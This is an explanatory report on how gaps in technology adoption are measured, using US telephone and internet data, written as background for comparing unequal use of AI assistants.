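# What past gaps in the spread of technology predict about unequal use of AI assistants

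## How is unequal spread of a technology measured?

New technologies reach some people years before others, and early adopters tend to have more schooling and higher social standing than later ones. The American sociologist Everett Rogers described this pattern for innovations in general, and researchers found it again when computers and the internet spread in the 1990s. By the end of that decade they were calling the gap the digital divide.

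An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude, that a person uses directly or inside another product. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, so records of who uses AI assistants cover only a few years. The telephone, the internet, the smartphone and online banking have longer records, and comparing AI assistants with them may show which of the present gaps in AI use will close. The comparison needs measures that mean the same thing for every technology, and the usual measures can give opposite results about whether a gap is growing or shrinking.

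### The adoption curve

The adoption rate is the share of a group that uses a technology, by some stated definition of use. Over time it usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. Rogers attributed the steep rise to imitation, as people who have adopted influence those who have not. He also sorted adopters by when they adopt, into five classes that Dolničar (2008) lists in *Application of an integral methodological approach to measuring the dynamics*: innovators (the first 2.5 percent), early adopters (the next 13.5 percent), the early majority (34 percent), the late majority (34 percent) and laggards (the last 16 percent).

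The simplest formula for the S is the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the adoption rate in year t, t0 is the year in which half the group has adopted, and r sets the steepness. At r = 0.4 a group needs eleven years to climb from 10 to 90 percent. The formula can also be turned round:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − t0)

If p is the share of a group that uses a technology, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of users for each non-user, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. When adoption follows a logistic curve, the log-odds rise in a straight line over time, which makes them easy to compare between groups. Marketing researchers also use more elaborate curves, such as the Bass model, which separates the influence of advertising from that of other users.

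*US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* presents the logistic, or S-shaped, curve as typical of American telecommunications, but warns that adoption can also fall. DVD players, which displaced the video recorder, are now in fewer than 30 percent of households. In *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon*, van Dijk and Hacker (2003) raise two deeper objections to the S-curve. It assumes a single identifiable product, yet a computer in 2000 was very different from one in 1990. It also assumes that everyone will eventually adopt the technology, which may be false if the technology is complicated or expensive. Both objections also apply to AI assistants, whose abilities change from year to year under the same brand names.

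### Four ways to state a gap

Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another use some technology. The point gap is the first rate minus the second, here 20 percentage points. The ratio gap is the first rate divided by the second, here 1.5. The log-odds gap is the difference between the two groups' log-odds, here 0.81. The lag is the number of years by which the second group reaches a given rate after the first. Measuring the lag takes a series of surveys over time.

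Now let two groups of equal size follow logistic curves with r = 0.4, the late group five years behind the early one.

| Year | Early group | Late group | Both together | Point gap | Ratio gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.6 | 7.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 6.9% | 10.1 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 31.0% | 38.1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 12.5 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 46.2 | 2.7 | 2 |
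| 15 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 38.1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 93.1% | 10.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 25 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2 |

The late group follows the same path as the early group, five years behind. The gap in percentage points rises to about 46 at the midpoint and then falls, while the ratio shrinks throughout. The log-odds gap stays at 2, which is the growth rate times the lag (0.4 × 5). Someone comparing year 10 with year 5 could truthfully report that the gap has almost quadrupled in percentage points or that it has fallen by more than a third as a ratio.

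The ratio also depends on whether one counts users or non-users. In year 20, 1.8 percent of the early group and 11.9 percent of the late group are non-users, so people in the late group are 6.6 times as likely to be non-users, even though the ratio of users is close to 1. The log-odds gap is the same size either way.

In a smaller example from Dolničar, no two measures agree. One group goes from 10 percent in 2003 to 15 in 2004 and 20 in 2006, while the other goes from 5 to 10 to 15 in the same years. The gap stays at 5 percentage points, but the ratio between the groups falls from 2 to 1.33. The lag grows from one year to two, because the first group reached 15 percent in 2004 and the second only in 2006.

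The same problem appears in real data on American internet use, where the income gap narrowed by one measure and widened by two others. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, used Census Bureau surveys to track internet use by family income. Between December 1998 and September 2001, use rose from 13.7 to 25.0 percent among people in households with less than $15,000 a year, and from 58.9 to 78.9 percent among those with $75,000 or more. The agency stressed growth rates, which were 25 percent a year for the poorest group and 11 percent for the richest. The ratio between the two groups' rates of use fell from 4.3 to 3.2, but the gap in percentage points widened from 45.2 to 53.9, and the log-odds gap rose from 2.20 to 2.42.

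Steven Martin, a sociologist at the University of Maryland, objected for this reason. According to *Figures Don't Lie but, Liars Figure* (2003), a blog's copy of a New York Times article, Martin calculated that the odds of being online had grown by a factor of 2.1 for the poorest families and 2.6 for the richest. He estimated that 90 percent of the poorest might not be online until 2013. The Bush administration had moved to end funding for community computing centres soon after the agency's report came out.

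Martin had the better measure, but it changed only modestly, and some of the change may come from how the income brackets are defined. NTIA's brackets are fixed in dollars, and over the period the number of people in the lowest fell from 37.9 to 31.4 million, while the number in the highest grew from 42.2 to 56.4 million. The people left in the lowest bracket are probably worse off, relative to everyone else, than those who were in it before.

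The people in an age group also change over time. As NTIA pointed out, most 55-year-olds in September 2001 had been 51 when the Census Bureau first asked about internet use, so the rate at age 55 could rise without anyone of that age going online for the first time. This is called cohort replacement, and it can close an age gap even if no older non-user goes online.

No measure works well when rates are very low. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026), which compares 16 European countries, reports that 65.8 percent of people with high education in Romania used the internet in 2006, compared with 1.7 percent of those with low education, a ratio of 39. If the survey had found one more user in every hundred people with low education, the ratio would have been 24, and the log-odds gap would have fallen from 4.7 to 4.2.

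The log-odds gap is the most useful of the four measures for comparing technologies, because it does not change just because adoption has risen. But it stays constant only when both groups' adoption curves are equally steep and level off at the same ceiling, and it is hard to picture. The point gap is easier to act on, because a government that puts a service online wants to know how many people in a hundred it will shut out.

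### Faster spread and more equal spread

Fast adoption does not imply that a technology will be shared widely, as the worked example shows. If the speed doubles to r = 0.8 and the lag halves to two and a half years, the early group is still at 73.1 percent and the late group at 26.9 percent when half of all people use the new technology. The rates in every other row of the table are also unchanged, but adoption takes half the time. Speed times lag is still 2, and for groups of given size, that product alone determines the two groups' rates at each overall level of adoption.

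The late group does gain something, since it spends half as long behind. But a fast technology needs a shorter lag to spread as equally as a slow one. If the speed doubles and the lag stays at five years, the log-odds gap becomes 4, and the gap at the halfway mark is 76 percentage points instead of 46.

Comparing two technologies a fixed number of years after launch confuses how fast each one spread with how unequally it spread. The faster one will be further along its adoption curve, and its percentage-point gap between groups may look large or small for that reason alone. Comparing them at the same overall adoption rate, called a same-stage comparison, avoids this problem.

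Watanabe notes that this approach has its own weakness, because the population changes between one technology and the next. Europe has a larger share of highly educated people now than it had when the internet was spreading. With a log-odds gap of 2 and an overall rate of 50 percent, the ratio gap is 3.5 if three quarters of the population belong to the early group, but 2.1 if only a quarter do.

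### What counts as use

All of these calculations start from a count of users, and surveys count them differently. Some ask whether a person has ever used the technology, and others ask about daily use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks about use in the last three months, for the internet since 2002 and for generative AI since 2025. Researchers who work from a company's logs set their own threshold. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, left out everyone with fewer than five conversations to filter out people who only tried it once or twice.

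Having "ever" used a technology is the loosest of these measures. Within a fixed group of people, the share can only go up, since those who stop still count. Pew Research Center's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* (2003) found that many people did not fit a simple division into users and non-users, because some were on and off the internet and others were offline but close to someone who was online. The Society Pages, a sociology website, gave the popularity of the "ever" question as one reason people believed the divide was over.

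A stricter definition of use can make the gap between two groups smaller or larger. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of another have tried an AI assistant, a gap of 30 percentage points and a ratio of 1.6. If half of those who tried it in each group now use it daily, the daily rates are 40 and 25 percent, so the gap shrinks to 15 points and the ratio stays at 1.6. If instead 60 percent of those who tried it in the first group and 30 percent in the second now use it daily, the rates are 48 and 15 percent, so the gap grows to 33 points and the ratio doubles to 3.2.

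The definition of a user also affects where a technology falls on its adoption curve. This imaginary assistant is past the midpoint if we count everyone who has ever used it, but well short of it if we count only daily users. Comparing two technologies at the same stage therefore works only if we use the same definition for both.

### Access, use and outcome

Someone with a connection may still get little from it. Van Dijk and Hacker distinguished four barriers: lack of interest or confidence, lack of equipment, lack of skill, and lack of significant opportunities to use the technology. They complained that public debate dealt almost entirely with equipment. DiMaggio and Hargittai likewise urged researchers to shift their attention from the divide between haves and have-nots to inequalities in equipment, freedom of use, skill, social support and purpose among people already online.

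Researchers now sort these inequalities into three levels. The first-level divide is a gap in who has access to the technology. The second-level divide is a gap in how often, how skilfully and for what purposes people use it. The reference entry *Digital Divide* (2017) credits the term "second-level divide" to the sociologist Eszter Hargittai. The third-level divide is a gap in outcomes, the benefits and harms that people end up with.

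The levels need different evidence, and different groups may be at a disadvantage at each. In a 1998 Dutch survey used by Van Dijk and Hacker, household income was the strongest predictor of who owned a computer. Income had a smaller effect or none on skill and use, where age and gender mattered far more. Among computer users, all of whom an adoption rate would count alike, 67 percent of those aged 65 and over had few or no digital skills, against 27 percent of those aged 18 to 34.

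### Normalisation and stratification

DiMaggio and Cohen observe in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities* that without a model of how a technology spreads, nobody can tell whether a given inequality is a long-term problem. The political scientist Pippa Norris supplied two such models in her 2001 book *Digital Divide*. In the chapter *Wired World*, she asked whether the internet was following the same course as radio, the telephone and television.

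In the normalisation model, which fits Rogers's theory, adoption in every group eventually reaches the same ceiling, at or near 100 percent. Gaps widen early, while adoption in the leading group is rising, and disappear after that group reaches the ceiling and the others catch up. In the stratification model, one group starts later and levels off at a lower rate of adoption, so part of the gap is permanent.

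Those who expected normalisation could point to falling prices and to radio, television and the telephone, which had reached nearly every household in rich countries. Their opponents replied that computers need replacing much sooner than telephones, and that software and services still cost money after hardware becomes cheap. Some people also see no use for the technology and would decline it even if it were free, though whether their non-use is a problem or a choice is a separate dispute.

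Early data do little to show which model is right. If the late group in the worked example has a ceiling of 70 percent and nothing else changes, its rate in year 10 is 8.3 percent instead of 11.9, which would look like a slightly longer lag. By year 25 its rate has leveled off near 69 percent, while the early group's is close to 100. The log-odds gap, which would have stayed at 2 without the lower ceiling, is then above 5, but most of the increase comes after year 15. Dolničar considers it almost impossible to determine the final level during the first phase of adoption.

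Van Dijk and Hacker took a position between the two. They expected gaps in possession to more or less close, if only because nearly everyone in the leading groups would already have the technology, but thought gaps in skill and use were likely to grow. They argued that computers have far more uses than televisions, so people who already have education, useful contacts and demanding jobs can get more out of them.

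Van Dijk and Hacker forecast that gaps in skill and use would grow, but the Dutch research team whose survey they used disagreed. The team found that differences in skill and use were smaller than differences in ownership, and saw no unbridgeable divide and no need for government to step in. Van Dijk and Hacker answered that a survey taken at a single moment cannot show how a gap will change. That is true, but it counts against their forecast as much as against the team's conclusion, and they conceded that they had no data over time to prove the forecast.

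## How did the telephone reach most homes, and who was left without one?

The telephone went on sale in the United States in the late 1870s, and by 1970 nine homes in ten had one. Its first users were railway stations, stock exchanges, large companies and rich families, according to *Early Last-Mile Telephones* (Lewis, 2026), a University of Michigan case study. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894, independent companies entered the business and telephones spread quickly through the big cities.

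The Federal Communications Commission's *Universal Service Monitoring Report* (2025) has the longest record of telephones in American homes. The share of occupied homes with a telephone was 35.0 percent in 1920, 40.9 in 1930, 36.9 in 1940, 61.8 in 1950, 78.3 in 1960 and 90.5 in 1970.

From 1940 to 1970 these figures follow a logistic curve fairly well. The log-odds rise by 0.8 to 1.0 each decade, or about 0.09 a year, and at that pace the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 47 years. The earlier figures do not fit that curve. A forecaster in 1930 who drew a logistic curve through the 1920 and 1930 rates would have predicted telephones in 47 percent of homes in 1940, ten points too high, and 65 percent in 1970, twenty-five points too low.

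In some other countries, few homes ever had a landline, and many people's first telephone was a mobile phone. The American record is useful because it is long enough to show the share of homes with a telephone falling, recovering, and then growing slowly in the last stage of its spread.

### The retreat from the farms

In 1920, 38.7 percent of American farms had telephones, slightly more than in the country as a whole. By 1940 farms were far behind. The sociologist Claude Fischer found in *Technology's Retreat* (1987) that a million fewer farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone lost it.

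The national figures come from *Farm Facilities, Farm Equipment*, in the 1959 Census of Agriculture, and the regional figures come from a companion table, *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Year | All homes | All farms | Northern farms | Southern farms | North–South log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 35.0% | 38.7% | 61.9% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
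| 1930 | 40.9% | 34.0% | 59.5% | 13.7% | 2.2 |
| 1940 | 36.9% | 25.0% | 42.7% | 9.4% | 2.0 |
| 1950 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 61.5% | 16.1% | 2.1 |
| 1959 (all homes: 1960) | 78.3% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 45.3% | 1.6 |

The number of farms fell by only about 5 percent between 1920 and 1940, which explains little of the drop in farm telephones. Families who stayed on their farms gave up telephone service they already had. In Kansas, the share of farms with a telephone fell from 77.9 to 51.0 percent, and in Mississippi from 10.4 to 2.8 percent.

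The Great Depression is the obvious explanation for the decline. Lewis describes rural lines from before the First World War decaying in its wake, and mentions high cost as a possible reason for families to give up their telephones. The Depression certainly did damage in towns too. According to Hagley's *By 1930, almost 41% of American housing units featured a telephone*, a note from a business history archive, more than 2.5 million households had cancelled by 1933, leaving fewer than a third of homes with a telephone. The census, taken every ten years, doesn't show the full drop because some families had resumed service by 1940.

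Farms began losing telephones before the Depression. Between 1920 and 1930, about 359,000 farms lost theirs, 14 percent of those that had one, while the share of all homes with a telephone rose by six percentage points. The Depression then roughly doubled the rate of loss on farms, to 29 percent over the next decade.

Part of the explanation is probably that farm families were paying for much worse service than people in towns got. Many had built the lines themselves. Indiana Public Media describes neighbours who organised their own telephone company and cut the poles, and small systems that sometimes linked one household to only one other. Spending on cars was probably another part. Reed's *Book Review* (2000) of Fischer's later history, *America Calling*, recounts that telephone managers long sold the telephone as a practical tool and changed their advertising in the 1920s after they noticed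 that more Americans were buying cars instead. This account is about Americans in general, and farmers may have had further reasons.

Whatever its causes, the decline fits the S-curve poorly. People dropped the service because it needed regular payment and upkeep and, for many of them, was no longer worth it, not because a better telephone had replaced it. A 1940 survey that asked whether a family had ever had a telephone would have missed the decline. Farms had been ahead in 1920, so a forecast based on that lead would have been wrong about them for at least the next forty years.

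The gap between Southern farms and the Northern farms ahead of them was much steadier. The share of farms with telephones fell and then recovered in both regions, and the gap moved between 33 and 46 percentage points. Measured in log-odds, however, it stayed close to 2 for thirty years and had narrowed only to 1.6 by 1959.

### How the farms came back

The Rural Telephone Act of 1949 allowed the Rural Electrification Administration, which already made cheap loans for power lines, to lend for telephone lines too. The main farm organisations supported the bill, but the Bell company opposed it, fearing that the money would help small companies and cooperatives compete. Lewis credits federal aid with the expansion that followed in the 1950s.

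The census figures only partly support the view that the loans brought telephones to farms. The number of farms with telephones rose by about 531,000 between 1940 and 1950, before the loans could have built much, and by 349,000 between 1950 and 1959. Wartime and post-war prosperity is the most likely reason for the larger, earlier gain. The location of the later gains is stronger evidence for the loans. Nine tenths of the net increase in the 1950s was in the South, which had the fewest lines and the most to gain from cheap credit, while the number of farms with telephones in the North fell slightly.

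Between 1954 and 1959 the share of farms with a telephone rose from 48.8 to 65.0 percent, mostly because there were fewer farms. The number of farms with a telephone rose by just 3 percent, while the total number of farms fell by 1.08 million, partly because the Census Bureau had narrowed its definition of a farm. Had the total stayed the same, the share would have reached only about 50 percent. Most of the farms no longer counted were smaller than 50 acres, and many of them presumably had no telephone. A group's adoption rate can rise because non-users leave the group, and the people who left farming may have been no more likely to have a telephone after moving to town.

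By the 1990s farm owners were ahead again. In 1993, 98.6 percent of households with farm income had a telephone, compared with 94.1 percent of other households. These figures are from the Current Population Survey, a large monthly survey by the Census Bureau, as reported in *Trends in Telephone Penetration in the United States 1984-1994* (Schement, Belinfante and Povich, 1997). The paper suggests that farmers, like other self-employed people, need a telephone for business and can deduct the cost from their taxes.

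### The last six percent

For a long time, nobody carefully measured how many homes still lacked a telephone. Analysts divided the number of residential lines by the number of households, which overstated coverage once families began to order second lines and buy second homes. In 1980 this method put coverage at 96 percent, but that year's census, which surveyed households directly, found that 92.9 percent had a telephone. The line count had missed more than two fifths of the homes without one.

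Schement and colleagues put the number without one in 1993 at about 5.6 million households and 14.8 million people. Most of them were poor, and the differences between groups were large for a technology more than a century old:

| Households in 1993 | Had a telephone |
|---|---|
| Received food stamps | 75.6% |
| Did not receive food stamps | 96.0% |
| Received welfare payments | 73.3% |
| Lived in public housing | 81.4% |
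| Owned their home | 98.0% |
| Single mothers with children | 82.6% |
| Married couples with children | 95.5% |

Wealth seems to have mattered as well as income. The roughly 30 percent of households with no income from dividends, rent or interest accounted for about two thirds of the homes without a telephone, some 3.8 million. Race made a difference too, but mainly among the poorest households. Among those with less than $5,000 a year, 76 percent of white families had a telephone, compared with about two thirds of Black and Hispanic families. Above $75,000, at least 99 percent of families in each group had one.

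Some people without a telephone at home could borrow one. Survey respondents who had none at home were asked whether they could be called on one elsewhere. Among the poorest households, 72.9 percent had their own telephone in 1993, and 78.9 percent had one at home or within reach. Borrowed access is limited because it depends on someone else's goodwill and is not much use in an emergency at night.

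The telephone gap between households with and without food stamps shrank from 24.9 percentage points in 1984 to 20.4 in 1993, but the log-odds gap barely changed, going from 1.9 to 2.0. Whether the gap was closing depends on the measure, as it did for the internet.

The gap in telephone access between poor and rich households did narrow after 1997. The FCC sorts households by income in 1984 dollars, so inflation does not move them between brackets. In the lowest bracket, under $10,000 (about $31,000 in 2025 dollars), 86.0 percent had a telephone in 1997 and 95.2 percent in 2025. In the highest, $40,000 or more, the share rose only from 98.2 to 98.5 percent. The gap fell from 12.2 percentage points to 3.3, and the log-odds gap from 2.2 to 1.2. Households in the lowest bracket were almost eight times as likely as those in the highest to have no telephone in 1997, and still about three times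 as likely in 2025.

The trend reversed between 2003 and 2005, when the rate fell in every income bracket, from 89.2 to 86.4 percent in the lowest and from 98.8 to 96.0 percent in the highest. Many families were then replacing landlines with mobile phones, and some may have told the interviewer that they had no telephone in the house. If so, part of the drop came from how people understood the question, not from a loss of service. The question now tells people to count mobile phones.

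### Older people had the most telephones

The telephone differed most clearly from what people now expect of new technology in that older householders were more likely than younger ones to have it. In 1993, 83.3 percent of households headed by someone under 25 had a telephone, compared with 93.5 percent where the head was aged 25 to 54 and 97.6 percent where the head was 70 or over. Among households that received Social Security (the federal pension) or railroad retirement pay, 96.6 percent had one, compared with 93.3 percent of the rest. Young Black householders were worst off. Only half of those under 25 had a telephone at home in late 1983, and 70 percent did ten years later.

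Two things probably explain why older people were more likely to have a telephone. They were more likely than younger people to own a home and have savings, and less likely to rent, move often or live on low pay. They had also had more time to get one. Someone aged 75 in 1993 had been a small child when a third of homes had a telephone, and had lived through the rise to 94 percent.

So older people do not always lag behind. Once a technology has been around for a lifetime, they can be more likely than the young to have it, even if many non-users remain. These figures come from late in the telephone's spread, so they are not evidence of whether older people were slow to adopt it in the 1920s. By 2025 the age gap had almost disappeared: 97.5 percent of the youngest householders had a telephone, as did 97.3 percent of those aged 70 and over.

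Schement and colleagues concluded that telephone subsidies should not target older people. Until the end of 1992, Washington, DC limited its telephone discounts to people aged 65 or older, the group that needed them least, and fewer than 3,000 households received the monthly discount. After the city dropped the age limit, enrolment rose by 12,000.

### Universal service and Lifeline

The Communications Act of 1934 set the goal of making telephone service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States" at reasonable charges. Regulators call this universal service. Since the Telecommunications Act of 1996, telephone companies have had to pay into a fund for it. The fund collected about $5.37 a month per household in 2025, counting what businesses pay. About half of that went to areas where service is expensive to provide, and much of the rest went to schools, libraries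 and rural health care. Only 67 cents helped poor households pay for service.

That last part, Lifeline, began in 1985. It now takes up to $5.25 a month off a telephone bill or $9.25 off a broadband bill, with up to $25 more on tribal lands. A household qualifies if its income is no more than 135 percent of the federal poverty line or if it takes part in certain other aid programmes. A related programme, Link Up, helps with connection costs but has operated only on tribal lands since 2013. Lifeline had 7.4 million subscribers in June 2025, and 96 percent of them used it for wireless service.

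The main evidence from the early years that the assistance programmes worked is a comparison of states. Schement and colleagues found twelve states where the telephone rate among households with incomes under $10,000 rose by nine percentage points or more between 1984 and 1993. Eight of the twelve had joined the programmes early and promoted them. The rate fell significantly in three places: Illinois, where a lawsuit held up the programmes and Lifeline had no subscribers; Louisiana, which had no Lifeline programme; and Washington, DC, where Lifeline had an age limit.

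This evidence is only suggestive. The twelve states that gained had started low, at 74 percent on average, and the three that lost had started high, at 87 percent, so some of the movement would be expected from chance alone. The samples in each state were small, and the figures vary widely from year to year. Connecticut's went from 80.5 percent to 71.4 to 91.7 in three successive years. Four of the twelve states that gained were not among those the paper calls early and active.

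The national figures give a rougher test, since Lifeline's budget has changed abruptly more than once:

- In 1998 the government extended basic support to every state and raised it. Spending on Lifeline and Link Up went from $161 million to $464 million in a year. The telephone rate in the poorest income group was 86.0 percent in 1997, 85.7 in 1998 and 85.5 in 1999.
- Between 2008 and 2012 spending rose from $822 million to $2.18 billion, as companies other than the traditional local carriers, many of them wireless, signed up customers. The rate in the poorest group rose by 2.3 points, against 0.7 for all households.
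- Between 2012 and 2019 spending fell by 57 percent. The poorest group's rate went up again, from 92.0 to 93.1 percent.

If the subsidy were the main reason poor families kept their telephones, the first change should have increased the share of them with service and the third should have reduced it. The second change is the best evidence of an effect, but wireless service was also getting cheaper at the time. A good test would compare similar households that did and did not get the discount. Yearly totals can't replace that test, but they do suggest that many Lifeline customers would have had a telephone without the discount.

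Lifeline also can't explain most of the growth in telephone access, because more than 90 percent of homes already had a telephone fifteen years before the program began. Government may well have helped in other ways, since universal service was already national policy then and regulators oversaw the Bell company's rates. But incomes were also rising, and higher-income households were more likely to have a telephone at every date for which there are figures.

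Falling relative prices drove much of the telephone's later spread. From 1974 to 2024, consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent a year and the price of telephone service by only 1.1 percent, so telephone service became almost three quarters cheaper relative to everything else. Between December 2009 and July 2025, landline service became 60 percent more expensive and wireless service 27 percent cheaper. The poorest households gained most in those years, when the mobile phone was the cheap option.

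Nearly all households poor enough to qualify for Lifeline now had telephone service, but paying for it remained much harder for them. In 2024 they spent an average of 5.1 percent of their after-tax income on it, compared with 1.6 percent for households in general. Their average share was more than twice the FCC's benchmark for telephone bills, which is 2 percent of income.

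## Which internet gaps closed, and which did not?

Internet use among American adults took about 19 years to rise from half to nine in ten, a little less time than the telephone took to make the same climb among American homes. The longest record is in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), which combines the center's surveys since early 2000. The share of adults who used the internet was 52 percent in 2000, 90 percent in 2019 and 97 percent in 2026.

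The series covers the whole period of catching up, but it begins with half of adults already online, so it misses the early years when the first users pulled ahead. By 2026 most gaps in internet use were small, but the home broadband gap between poor and rich households was about as wide as in 2013.

### Who caught up, and how long it took

The lag in the last column is the number of years the later group took to reach the earlier group's 2000 rate.

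| Later group | Earlier group | Rates in 2000 | Rates in 2026 | Point gap in 2000 and 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | Under 30 | 14% and 70% | 89% and 99% | 56 and 10 | 19 years |
| Household income under $30,000 | Top income bracket | 34% and 81% | 91% and 99% | 47 and 8 | 18 years |
| Black adults | White adults | 38% and 53% | 93% and 97% | 15 and 4 | 5 years |
| Rural residents | Suburban residents | 42% and 56% | 95% and 97% | 14 and 2 | 5 years |

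These lags could easily be off by a year or two, because poll results fluctuate. In the lowest income bracket, Pew found 58 percent online in 2007, 54 percent in 2008 and 60 percent in 2009.

Groups in between took less time. People aged 50 to 64 took six years to reach the 70 percent that under-30s had in 2000, and households with $30,000 to $50,000 took ten years to reach the top bracket's 81 percent. Men led women by four percentage points in 2000, and the two were level by 2013. Hispanic adults were seven points behind white adults in 2010, when the series began listing them separately, and had caught up by 2021.

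Education made as much difference as age. In 2000, 78 percent of college graduates were online, compared with 40 percent of people who had only finished high school and 19 percent of those who had not. High school graduates reached 78 percent in 2015, but only 71 percent of people without a high school diploma were online in 2019. After that Pew merged the two less-educated groups, and 93 percent of the merged group used the internet in 2026, compared with 99 percent of college graduates.

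Poor and old Americans caught up in percentage points but gained little ground in log-odds. The log-odds gap between the lowest and highest income brackets was 2.1 in 2000, 2.5 in 2010, 2.4 in 2019 and 2.3 in 2026. Between the oldest and youngest adults it was 2.7 in both 2000 and 2010, and 2.9 in 2015. Poor and old Americans followed much the same curve as rich and young ones, nearly two decades behind. The percentage-point gap shrank because almost all rich and young Americans already used the internet. The normalisation model predicts this pattern.

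Some of the rise among people aged 65 and over is cohort replacement, as people who already used the internet reached 65. The income brackets, like NTIA's, are not adjusted for inflation. By the price table the FCC uses for its telephone figures, $30,000 in 2000 bought about as much as $56,000 in 2025, so people in today's lowest bracket are much poorer than people in the lowest bracket of 2000. The next bracket up, $30,000 to $70,000, was at 97 percent in 2026, so households as well off as the lowest bracket of 2000 would now fall between 91 and 97 percent. The true income gap has therefore closed further than the table suggests, and the true lag is probably shorter than 18 years.

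Lately the catching up has paused. The rate among people aged 65 and over was 88 percent in 2023, then 90, 90 and 89 percent in the next three surveys. In the lowest income bracket it rose from 87 percent in 2023 to 91 percent and has stayed there, and among people with a high school education or less it rose from 90 to 93 percent and has also stayed there. The rates in these groups may level off a little below 100 percent, as the stratification model predicts. But four surveys are too few to tell, and differences of a point or two are within the margin of error.

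The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, counts a population as fully online at 95 percent because some of the remaining non-users may not want the internet (*Almost three-quarters of the population are online*, 2025). American adults as a whole reached that mark in 2023, but older people, the poorest households, the least educated and Black adults had not reached it by 2026. The remaining gap by income is only eight percentage points, but adults in the lowest bracket are still about nine times as likely to be offline as those in the highest.

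### Did older people really catch up so fast?

The largest change in the record came between 2021 and 2023, when internet use among people aged 65 and over rose from 75 to 88 percent and their gap with under-30s fell from 24 percentage points to 9. Pew also stopped interviewing people by telephone in those two years, which may explain part of the change.

Pew Research Center interviewed people by telephone until 2021. For the 2023 survey, it drew a sample of home addresses, and 5,733 adults answered on the web or by mail (Pew Research Center, 2024). Since 2024, people have also been able to answer by telephone. Changing a survey's method can change who answers and how they answer, which researchers call mode effects. When Pew announced the change, Colleen McClain, a senior researcher, said the team had tried to keep the new results as comparable as possible with the old.

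The earlier trend does not explain the jump. From 2011 to 2021 the rate among people aged 65 and over rose by a little under three points a year, and at that pace it would have been about 80 percent in 2023, not 88.

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey offers a separate check because its method did not change in 2023. The Bureau uses it to ask what internet service people have at home, and the FCC publishes the results by age. Home service is a different measure from internet use, since someone can live in a home with service and never use it, or use the internet only at a library.

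| Year | Aged 65 and over with high-speed service at home (Census Bureau) | Aged 65 and over who use the internet (Pew) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 71.1% | 64% | −7 |
| 2018 | 76.1% | 66% | −10 |
| 2019 | 78.0% | 73% | −5 |
| 2021 | 83.1% | 75% | −8 |
| 2023 | 86.5% | 88% | +2 |
| 2024 | 88.2% | 90% | +2 |

In every telephone poll, fewer older people used the internet than had it at home, but both later surveys found the opposite. If the old difference of five to ten points had continued, the 2023 figure would have been between 77 and 82 percent, in line with the earlier trend. The change of survey probably caused more than half of the 13-point jump.

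This does not show which method is more accurate. Older people who are offline may be less willing to fill in a postal questionnaire, in which case the recent figures are too high and the age gap is wider than ten points. Or the telephone polls may have reached too many offline people, in which case older Americans caught up earlier and more gradually than the series implies. If the telephone polls were eight points too low for people aged 65 and over, that group reached 70 percent in 2015, a lag of about 15 years instead of 19.

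The change in the survey does not explain every jump. Use among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 88 to 96 percent between 2019 and 2021, when the polls were still by telephone. The pandemic is a likely reason, since it moved much of daily life online. Use in the lowest income bracket rose only from 86 to 87 percent when the survey changed, so the evidence for the income gap's long decline is stronger than the evidence for the last narrowing of the age gap.

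### The gap in home broadband

Home broadband, a high-speed connection that a household subscribes to, spread quickly at first, from 1 percent of adults in March 2000 to 70 percent in 2013. Growth has been slow since then, with 80 percent having it in 2023 and 78 percent in 2026.

In both 2021 and 2026, 57 percent of people in the lowest income bracket and 92 percent in the highest had home broadband. The top bracket started at $75,000 in 2021 and $100,000 in 2026, but the two thresholds are close after inflation. The bottom bracket ended at $30,000 in both years, so after inflation its members were somewhat poorer in 2026, and broadband may have become slightly more common among comparable households.

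The gap was as wide as 54 points in December 2008. In every survey from 2013 to 2026 it was between 34 and 46 points, with no clear trend. *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides* (McClain and Bishop, 2026) reports a gap of 40 points in 2025, and a year later it was 35. Pew changed the wording of the broadband question several times between 2015 and 2018, which may account for some of the movement, but the gap appeared with every version.

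Compare the two income gaps, in internet use and in broadband:

| | Under $30,000 | Top bracket | Point gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use, 2010 | 61% | 95% | 34 | 2.5 |
| Internet use, 2026 | 91% | 99% | 8 | 2.3 |
| Home broadband, January 2010 | 45% | 87% | 42 | 2.1 |
| Home broadband, 2026 | 57% | 92% | 35 | 2.2 |

The gaps in internet use and broadband are about the same size in log-odds, and neither has changed much. Internet use kept rising until nearly everyone was online, so a log-odds gap of 2.3 amounts to eight percentage points. Broadband stopped spreading at around four fifths of adults, so almost the same log-odds gap amounts to 35 points. Late groups can follow the same path as early ones and still end up far behind if the technology stops spreading before they catch up.

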